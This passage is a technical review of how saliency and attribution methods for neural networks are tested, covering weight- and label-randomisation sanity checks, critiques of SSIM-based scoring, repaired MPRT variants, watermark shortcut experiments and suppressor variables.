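The network's design explains both results. It combines the question with every pair of positions in an 8 × 8 feature map, so a different question changes which units are active and therefore changes the z-plus shares. The choice of answer enters only at the end, and its effect disappears before the relevance reaches the picture. The map therefore shows which parts of the picture the network responded to because of the question, but not what led it to the answer. Retraining the final layers to call spheres cubes would leave the map unchanged.

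Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's designers, make a more general defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the early layers do not respond to part of a picture, the later layers cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should leave that part blank whatever the later layers do, so some similarity between maps is correct.

They also prove that strongly active units tend to remain important even if the layers above them are random. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the less active group contributes more to a positive sum is at most about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers, so part of the explanation should survive changes to those layers.

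This is a good reason to expect some overlap between two maps, and it will matter for experiments that scramble weights. It is a weaker defence of the cat and dog maps, because the early layers respond to both animals and a method can therefore favour one or the other. Gradient-based methods do produce different maps for different classes.

### Methods outside the proofs

The convergence problem arises only when a method modifies the backward pass. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use the true gradient, and Grad-CAM uses it down to the last convolutional layer. Occlusion, LIME and the general version of SHAP run the model on altered inputs instead of sending relevance back through its layers. Multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map reintroduces the problem, because the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which reconstructs the input.

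Newer rules need to be checked individually. Sixt and colleagues point out that applying LRP to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, amounts to unrolling it into a long chain of layers. Any rule that produces only positive relevance matrices should converge in such a chain too, but the speed would have to be measured for each design. For a rule written for another architecture, such as a transformer, the first things to check are whether its matrices can have negative entries and how much they mix relevance between units.

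## Experiments that scramble the model or its training labels

The proofs cover a few backward rules, mostly for random or infinitely deep networks. An experiment can test any method on an ordinary trained network, even if nobody has analysed the method's formula. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such experiments in 2018. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The other trains a new network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. Either way, the resulting network lacks what the original learned, so a map that depended on that learning should change.

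Both tests work like a randomisation test in statistics, which compares a real result with one from deliberately scrambled data. A failure is informative because a map that stays the same after the scrambling can't help anyone find a fault in the weights. A pass is much less informative, since a method can respond to the weights and still misrepresent them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore called the tests sanity checks and offered them as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

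An edge detector would fail both tests because it uses neither weights nor labels. Of the methods Adebayo and colleagues compared with an edge detector, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps and also responded least to scrambling. This similarity is weak evidence by itself. As a reviewer of their paper remarked, neural networks also process edges and shapes, so even an accurate map could contain many of them.

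### Random weights from the top down

The main experiment used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled it in 17 stages, from the layer that produces the logits down to the layer that receives the pixels, until no trained values remained. After each stage, they redrew the maps for the same photographs. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

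They used four measures of how similar the new maps were to the original. Two were rank correlations, which sort the pixels by score and compare the two orders, giving 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. One kept the signs of the scores and the other used only their sizes. The third was SSIM, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were almost exactly zero.

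The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. The Guided Backpropagation map did not change at any stage, and neither did the Guided Grad-CAM map, which is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps. Scrambling one layer at a time, with the rest left intact, gave the same pattern.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how changes in its maps are judged. Measured by SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM because they could see its maps change.

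Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and drew a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then drew the map for the same network with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could not have told from either map whether the network had learned anything about bones.

### When the signs change but the picture stays

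Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a junco, a small bird, in their explanations of a photograph after several stages of scrambling. SSIM and the rank correlation without signs stayed high, but the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost immediately.

Multiplying by the input can produce both results at once. Suppose a picture has four black pixels, stored as zero, and four others with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. At those four, the trained network has gradients of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the scrambled network has gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The black pixels score zero in both maps, whatever their gradients. The other scores are:

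| Pixel value | Trained network | Scrambled network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 |

Without the signs, both maps are exact copies of the picture and their rank correlation is 1, compared with 0.03 when the signs are kept. Real gradients also differ in size, so the maps they produce are not exact copies, but the bright parts of the picture still tend to get the largest scores.

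Adebayo and colleagues first reported the similarity in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which compared only the scores' absolute values. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that most of the correlation for integrated gradients on MNIST came from black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit picture is black, and with a black baseline those pixels all score zero for any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Even if only half the positions are zero in both maps and the rest are random positive numbers, the correlation exceeds 0.8.

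When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 after they randomized the output layer, and then levelled off. To find the source of the remaining correlation, they multiplied digits by random vectors, with no network involved, and got an average correlation of 0.42. So the digit accounts for nearly all the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

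So the scores from integrated gradients do depend on the weights. The conference paper that followed reported the correlation with and without signs. But a picture of the scores can still mislead people. Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative scores separately, which reveals that parts of an "8" switch sign as scrambling proceeds. They also point out that rescaling each map to full contrast hides a large drop in the total score. By completeness, this total equals the change in the output, which falls towards zero as the network loses its ability to recognise the digit. They concede that the display of attributions needs more work.

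For a linear model with random weights, each pixel's contribution is its value times a random number, so the correct map of contributions is a noisy copy of the photograph. The bird that remains visible in the integrated gradients map is therefore not an error in the method.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage of scrambling onwards, and their SSIM was about half as high. They recommend that users draw both versions to see how much of the picture comes from the input. This takes little extra work, although the version without the multiplication no longer satisfies completeness.

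### Shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks to memorise them, until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. The researchers then compared the maps of such a network with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures.

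Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed signs but kept the shape of the digit. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they looked like reasonable explanations even though the network had learned nothing true about digits.

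Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a map is the same for a network trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses and one trained with the diagnoses randomly reassigned, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. A reviewer of the paper was not fully convinced. A network has to tell pictures apart to memorise them, and the features it uses for this might also help classify them, so an accurate map could look similar for both networks. The reviewer still expected some difference. The objection doesn't apply when the weights are random, so a failure on shuffled labels is less conclusive than a failure on scrambled weights.

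### More failures, and a bug in the original code

In their main experiments, Adebayo and colleagues tested only two methods with modified backward rules, and both failed. Sixt and colleagues later ran the weight test on many more such methods. They scrambled the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer to the first and used SSIM to compare the new maps of 200 photographs with the originals. Scrambling the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole z-plus map without otherwise changing it, so they compared each new map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher SSIM.

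The results fell into two clusters. Maps from DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and LRP with the alpha-beta rule had an SSIM close to 1, even after scrambling reached the convolutional layers. So did maps from excitation backpropagation, which uses the z-plus rule, and RectGrad, a relative of Guided Backpropagation that keeps only the largest signals. Maps from DeepLIFT and the gradient-based methods changed clearly. The same clusters appeared on ResNet-50, and they match the groups Sixt and colleagues found when they changed the class instead of the weights.

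Sixt and colleagues drew maps for Guided Backpropagation that did not match the published ones, and they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code. The bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. A conference reviewer had already noticed that, in the submitted version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, pixel for pixel, as the Guided Backpropagation maps, although multiplying by Grad-CAM should have blanked out some corners. That may have been a separate fault.

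With the code corrected, Guided Backpropagation's maps do change when scrambling reaches the early layers, so the method doesn't ignore all the weights. The proofs suggest this should happen, since the early filters determine which parts of the picture the map copies. The bug may also partly explain the result of the X-ray comparison, in which every weight was random. But the more important finding still holds. When Sixt and colleagues scrambled only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed identical. This result comes from their own experiments, so it doesn't depend on the faulty code.

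### Text and object detectors

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Scrambling completely changed the word scores from integrated gradients, with or without the multiplication. The median cosine similarity between the original and new scores was close to zero.

They explain this by how the method scores words. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients gives each number a score. To get one score per word, the researchers add these scores up, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. The lists also have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, so the multiplication has little to copy.

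Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images do not carry over to text. This holds for how the maps look, but the difference appears smaller in their own measurements. The rank correlation with signs, which they also computed for the image maps, was close to zero after the first stage of scrambling. The contrast comes from SSIM, which they used only for images. Both experiments were small, with ten examples in the follow-up checks. The researchers suspect that scrambling made the image network's output fluctuate more sharply, which made adding up gradients along the path less accurate. Some of the change in the image maps may therefore be numerical error.

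In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three object detectors, which are networks that find several objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. They used four methods: Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. Each map explained either the class of an object or the position of one side of its box. For each combination, the researchers looked at 15 detections and judged the scrambled network's maps on six points, such as whether they resembled an edge detector's output and whether their texture had changed. The highest possible score was 7.

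| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three. They also give a simpler explanation for the first row. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient and its top score is the plain gradient's score.

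The last row shows a problem with SSIM. When the researchers scrambled Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern covered its Guided Backpropagation maps. The pattern had shifted across the picture but was still similar, so the SSIM with the original map was higher than for other combinations. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a pass. Its results section says every method passes the weight test, but its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both tests. The researchers ran the label test on only one detector, SSD, which they trained on sonar images of underwater rubbish with random labels and displaced boxes. No method failed, but for some kinds of object only the intensity and texture of the map changed.

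### Can the task cause a failure?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the correct maps for the two networks could then be nearly the same, and their similarity would not be evidence against the attribution method. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem because most show one centred object.

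They borrowed a formula from causal inference to describe the effect of the model on the map for a picture *x*:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ (*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)) Pr(*T* = *t* | *X* = *x*)

*S* is the map, *M*ₜ is a model trained on task *t*, and *M*′ is a random model. The formula averages the difference between the two models' maps over every task in which the picture could occur. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only natural tasks.

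So Yona and Greenfeld designed other tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. The Guided Backpropagation map for a whole digit was now clearly different from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. Each network's map highlighted the digit or shape it had been trained to name.

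The most realistic task used pairs of small photographs, one from a group that included espressos and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always that of the picture from the first group. The trained network was about 77% accurate. For an espresso next to a baboon, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one trained on ImageNet but not on this task, both methods highlighted both pictures.

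This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation does not depend on what a network has learned, but it is a weaker defence of the method than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld always compared whole networks, so the early layers differed as well as the late ones. If training on pairs made the early layers respond less to baboons, the map could omit the baboon without using the last layer. Their results are therefore compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding. Also, a nonzero average over tasks shows only that the map depends on the model in some task, which may not be the user's.

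The task also can't fully explain the original result, because the gradient passed on the same pictures that Guided Backpropagation failed on. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model. They worry that the test is too easy once the task is chosen carefully, since both methods then pass and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Noise gets the best score

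The gradient may have had an unfair advantage, however. Binder and colleagues proved that random noise does best on the weight test when SSIM measures the similarity. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, *A* and *B*, and multiplies two factors. One compares the average brightness of the patches. The other is

(2σ*ᴀʙ* + *C*) / (σ*ᴀ*² + σ*ʙ*² + *C*)

where σ*ᴀʙ* is the covariance, which measures how far the two patches vary together, σ*ᴀ*² and σ*ʙ*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.5, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. If the average brightness is fixed and the covariance can't be negative, no map can get a lower expected SSIM than one that is uncorrelated with the original.

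A program that ignores the network and prints random numbers would pass this test with a nearly perfect score, as Adebayo and colleagues' own check against noise implies. Gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate in a way that resembles noise, so part of their low similarity after scrambling may have nothing to do with the weights. The test can't separate the effect of these fluctuations from the effect of the weights, so a lower SSIM doesn't show that a method is better.

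Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely. Their earlier points about unresponsive regions and strongly active units apply here, because scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. They scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and compared LRP maps before and after. In both, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stood out. Maps of the twelfth layer's activity already had much the same pattern.

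The argument about strong units is limited because its figure of about 3% applies to groups of equal size. If the weak group is nine times as large, the same formula gives about 9%, and large groups of weakly active units are plausible in a wide network.

Skip connections provide a clearer case. Binder and colleagues scrambled a single convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34 and plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after. The two sets of logits were strongly correlated, because most of the signal had gone around the scrambled layer through the skip connection. Such a model is approximately *A*(*x*; θ) + *B*(*x*), where only *A* depends on the scrambled weights θ. A faithful map has to keep the part that explains *B*. The LRP map stayed nearly the same, and splitting it by route showed that only the part passing through the scrambled layer had changed.

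This defence works only if the network's output has also survived. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and found that scrambling the top layer was enough to reduce accuracy on ImageNet to chance. One would expect a map of where the network finds visual features to survive that, but not a map of why it chose one class over another.

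Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether scrambling changes the map at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass, which is how others had come to use it. They add that Guided Backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient when methods are tested by removing features from the input instead. In the abstract of the published version, which is milder than the preprint, they warn that the test "can be overinterpreted". They suggest leaving out features the model doesn't respond to and the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections, but this would need a different procedure for each architecture.

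### Repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues, who include two of Binder's co-authors, proposed two replacements. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), keeps the original comparison but removes noise from the maps beforehand by averaging each one over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does. About 50 copies are enough for a stable result.

As Binder and colleagues' theorem predicts, the gradient-based methods did worse after this averaging step, while Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the original gap. Hedström and colleagues also concede that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it before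 the test makes the method look different from the one people use.

The second replacement, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map has become:

*q* = (ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)) / ξ(*e*)

Here *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map of the scrambled network and ξ is the entropy of the scores. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over 100 bins of equal width, where *p* is the share of pixels whose scores fall in each bin. If half the pixels fall into one bin and half into another, the entropy is log 2. If scrambling spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy doubles to log 4, so *q* = 1. A higher *q* is considered better because a trained network's map should be focused and a random network's map should be disordered.

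The formula doesn't account for where scores fall on the map, because the bins only count how many pixels have a given score. If scrambling moved every score to a different pixel, the map would be unrecognisable, yet *q* would be zero. The measure also relies on the assumption that good maps start out simple, which gives an advantage to methods that produce clean pictures.

Efficient MPRT changed the rankings considerably and placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues included purely random scores as a control, which should rank last. The random scores ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the epsilon version of LRP ranked below them by small margins.

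They compared the tests themselves by measuring how stable each one's scores and rankings were under minor disturbances and whether they reacted to severe ones. A perfectly reliable test would score 1. In 16 comparisons, Efficient MPRT scored highest nine times, Smooth MPRT seven times and the original never. But all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were tiny. On VGG-16, for example, the three tests scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650 for one set of methods.

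Hedström and colleagues also recommend scrambling the layers from the bottom up, so that strong activations from intact lower layers can't carry over. In this order, SSIM fell faster for every method, and the gaps between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by scrambling from the top, appeared to depend on the weights.

This answers Binder and colleagues' objection but misses the fault that Sixt and colleagues identified. Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule use the early layers but ignore the late ones, and randomizing the early layers will change a map whether or not the method uses the last layer. Scrambling the whole network at once has the same weakness, so a good result on either repaired test is no evidence that a map reflects the network's choice of class.

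A related problem with the yes-or-no version is that every method in Hedström and colleagues' study passes, since they all changed at least somewhat under scrambling. Scrambling only the final layer makes the check more demanding, because the output changes completely and Guided Backpropagation's map does not.

### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers now routinely run these tests on new methods. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) introduces an attribution method for image classifiers and reports results from both the weight test and the label test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity and considers it suitable for any type of explanation for which similarity can be measured. *REPEAT* (2024) applies Efficient MPRT to maps that show how uncertain an explanation is.

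Scrambling layers cumulatively can miss a failure in a single layer. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method that explains why a network places two items close together or far apart. The researchers scrambled the layers cumulatively in both directions, and the correlations with the original map stayed between −0.18 and 0.30. They concluded that the maps depended strongly on the model. When they scrambled one layer at a time, three layers gave correlations of about 0.1, but the fourth gave 0.92. The map hardly depended on what that layer had learned, and the cumulative tests could not reveal this because other layers were random too.

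*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for aerial and satellite images, combines Efficient MPRT with the random-logit test, which Sixt and colleagues had also used. The random-logit test leaves the weights unchanged and compares the maps for two classes, which directly checks whether the map depends on the class. It also avoids the objection that a scrambled network is unlike the networks people use. But the random-logit test also measures similarity by SSIM, so a noisy method still has an advantage.

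## Experiments with a feature planted in the data

Scrambling a model's weights can show that a map does not depend on some of them, but not whether the map highlights the feature the model relies on. To test that, researchers need a model known to rely on a particular feature. They usually add a mark to the training pictures of one class, confirm that the trained model uses it as a shortcut, and check whether the maps highlight it. In the best-known case, though, researchers had not added the mark themselves.

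### The watermark in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics from small patches of a picture and feeds them to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

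The LRP maps were very different. For one picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse pictures had a similar watermark, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a picture of a horse, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The deep network's output hardly changed when they removed the watermark. They call shortcuts like the Fisher vector classifier's "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

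The edits would have proved the classifier's reliance on the watermark without any attribution method. LRP helped by showing the researchers where to look. It helped again when they grouped the maps of many pictures by similarity and found that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edge of the picture. They had missed this when inspecting maps by eye. The network's output changed when they changed the padding.

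But a map could also highlight a watermark because it stands out from its surroundings. The deep network's map is some evidence against this, since it did not change when the watermark was removed. However, the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, so the difference between their maps could partly come from the rules.

### One watermark, three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a control that earlier experiments lacked. They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In the confounded training set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the animal. A third set had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested each network on all three kinds of data.

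The table shows AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training set | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark was a useful clue and much worse when it was not, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three.

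Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark gets twice as much importance as an average pixel. These are the ratios for watermarked cats:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No-watermark training |
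|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. An edge detector gave the watermark 1.79.

The networks that had never seen a watermark had the highest ratios. If the maps mainly reflected the shortcut, the confounded networks should have had the highest. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratios, depending on the method. When only the confounded and balanced networks were compared, the kind of training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test picture.

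The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because half the pictures in that calculation had no watermark, and for them the kind of training hardly mattered. The published means and standard errors imply that the kind of training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. Even so, the results for the two kinds of training overlap too much for anyone to tell reliably from one map whether the network had learned the shortcut.

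### Did the networks react to the watermark?

A network can react to a watermark it never saw in training, because the watermark changes the pixels and may activate filters the network uses to recognise fur or ears. A map that highlights the watermark would then be correct, even though the network had learned nothing about watermarks.

The accuracy table suggests that this happened. The accuracy of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8% on clean pictures to 84.7% when most of the dogs had a watermark. The drop was smaller when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which suggests that on average it pushed these networks towards "cat". So the networks' high ratios are not obviously a mistake.

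The balanced networks are a better test. Adding the watermark to half the test pictures lowered their AUROC by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the confounded networks. But under integrated gradients, the watermark raised the importance of the area by 0.69 for cats, almost as much as in the confounded networks (0.78). The maps therefore did not reflect the large difference in how much the watermark affected performance.

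AUROC is only a rough measure of how a network reacts to the watermark, though, because the watermark could raise the scores of some pictures and lower those of others without changing the overall ranking much. Clark and colleagues had both versions of every picture but did not report how adding the watermark changed the output for each one.

They also discarded the signs of the scores. If half the pixels in a watermark each contribute 3 to the output and the other half each contribute −3, the watermark contributes nothing overall, but its average absolute score is 3, so it looks very important. A balanced network could produce this pattern by using some watermarked pixels to correct others. Comparing the signed scores with the change in each picture's output would show how often this happened.

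The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. Integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule depend heavily on pixel values, and DeconvNet and the alpha-beta rule modify the backward pass. Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion, and they did not repeat the horse experiment. They took their alpha-beta settings from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who had used them for the deep network, not for the classifier that relied on the watermark.

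### Lightness and inverted colours

In their second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a mark. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded set again learned the shortcut, with an AUROC of 96.8% on confounded pictures and 64.3% on balanced ones.

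The researchers measured how much of each map's importance went to the lightness channel. For four of the five methods, lightness scored higher in brighter pictures and lower in darker ones, however the network had been trained. A method that tracked the shortcut should have given more importance to lightness in both dark and bright pictures, since darkness indicated an animal and brightness a vehicle. Only DeconvNet did this, and the increase was slight. It showed no noticeable difference for the networks that weren't confounded.

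They also repeated the watermark study with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermarked area now scored lower when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. DeconvNet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance.

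The reversal occurs because the attributions depend on the baseline, as Kindermans and colleagues found by shifting the inputs. With inverted coding, a baseline of zero is a white picture instead of a black one, so the bright watermark moves pixels closer to the baseline and leaves less change to attribute. A user who reads each map as a list of what the network relies on would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

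### How a useless feature can help

A feature that doesn't predict the label on its own can still improve a prediction. Such a feature is called a suppressor. In the balanced pictures, a network might use the visible parts of the watermark to estimate what the animal underneath looks like.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example of a suppressor. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can then predict the disease better by comparing a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for that age. Age is a suppressor because it makes blood pressure more informative but does not predict the disease by itself.

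The simplest version, which appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two features. The first is the signal plus a disturbance, *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, and the second is the disturbance alone, *x*₂ = *d*. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the signal exactly. Suppose *s* is the label and that *s* and *d* are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability:

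| Label *s* | Disturbance *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Marginal Shapley scores | Conditional Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−½, −½) |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |

*x*₂ is equally likely to be 1 for either label, so it is useless by itself. *x*₁ determines the label in two of the four cases, but when it is 0, the label could be either. Predicting the label correctly every time requires both features.

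The gradient is (1, −1), so the features look equally important. In the second row, marginal Shapley scores and integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) assign all the attribution to the feature unrelated to the label.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues consider two features with correlated noise, where only the first also contains the signal. If the noise has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, the best linear model gives the second feature a weight of −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times that of the first. When *s*₁ is twice *s*₂ and *c* is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large as the informative feature's and has the opposite sign. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

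### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues think it is an error for most purposes people have in mind. They propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all lack this property.

Without it, they argue, a doctor can't check a model by comparing its important features with known symptoms, because a good model's important features may be unrelated to the disease. A high score for race or sex doesn't prove discrimination either, since the model may be using that feature to remove its influence from other features. And a scientist looking for the causes of a disease could waste time on a suppressor.

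They even question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the example, increasing the disturbance in the real world raises *x*₁ and *x*₂ by the same amount, so the output stays the same. But increasing only the *x*₂ value entered into the model lowers the output by the amount of the increase. The dispute is largely about which of these changes an attribution should describe. Most methods describe the change to the model's input, and for that change the suppressor clearly matters.

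In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare marginal Shapley values, which they call interventional, with conditional ones, which they call observational. They argue that the right choice between them depends on the application. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

They first applied both kinds of score to a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind and replaced the top-ranked features with average values, one at a time. Replacing features in the order of the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model therefore needs an explanation that is true to the model.

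In the second application, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who cares more about the data than about this particular model.

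Conditional scores can still credit suppressors, however. In the second row of the table, *x*₂ gets half the credit because it resolves the ambiguity left by *x*₁. Haufe and colleagues therefore list conditional SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors.

Crediting a suppressor therefore accurately describes how the model computes its output, but it is a mistake to infer that the feature is associated with the label. A user looking for weaknesses in the model may also want to know about the suppressor, because if the sensor that measures *x*₂ fails, the model loses its correction and its predictions get worse.

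*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, such as a watermark that is more common in one class. In simple cases, a user can tell them apart by checking whether the highlighted feature is associated with the label in the training data. Clark and colleagues likewise recommend combining the model with statistical tests of individual features.

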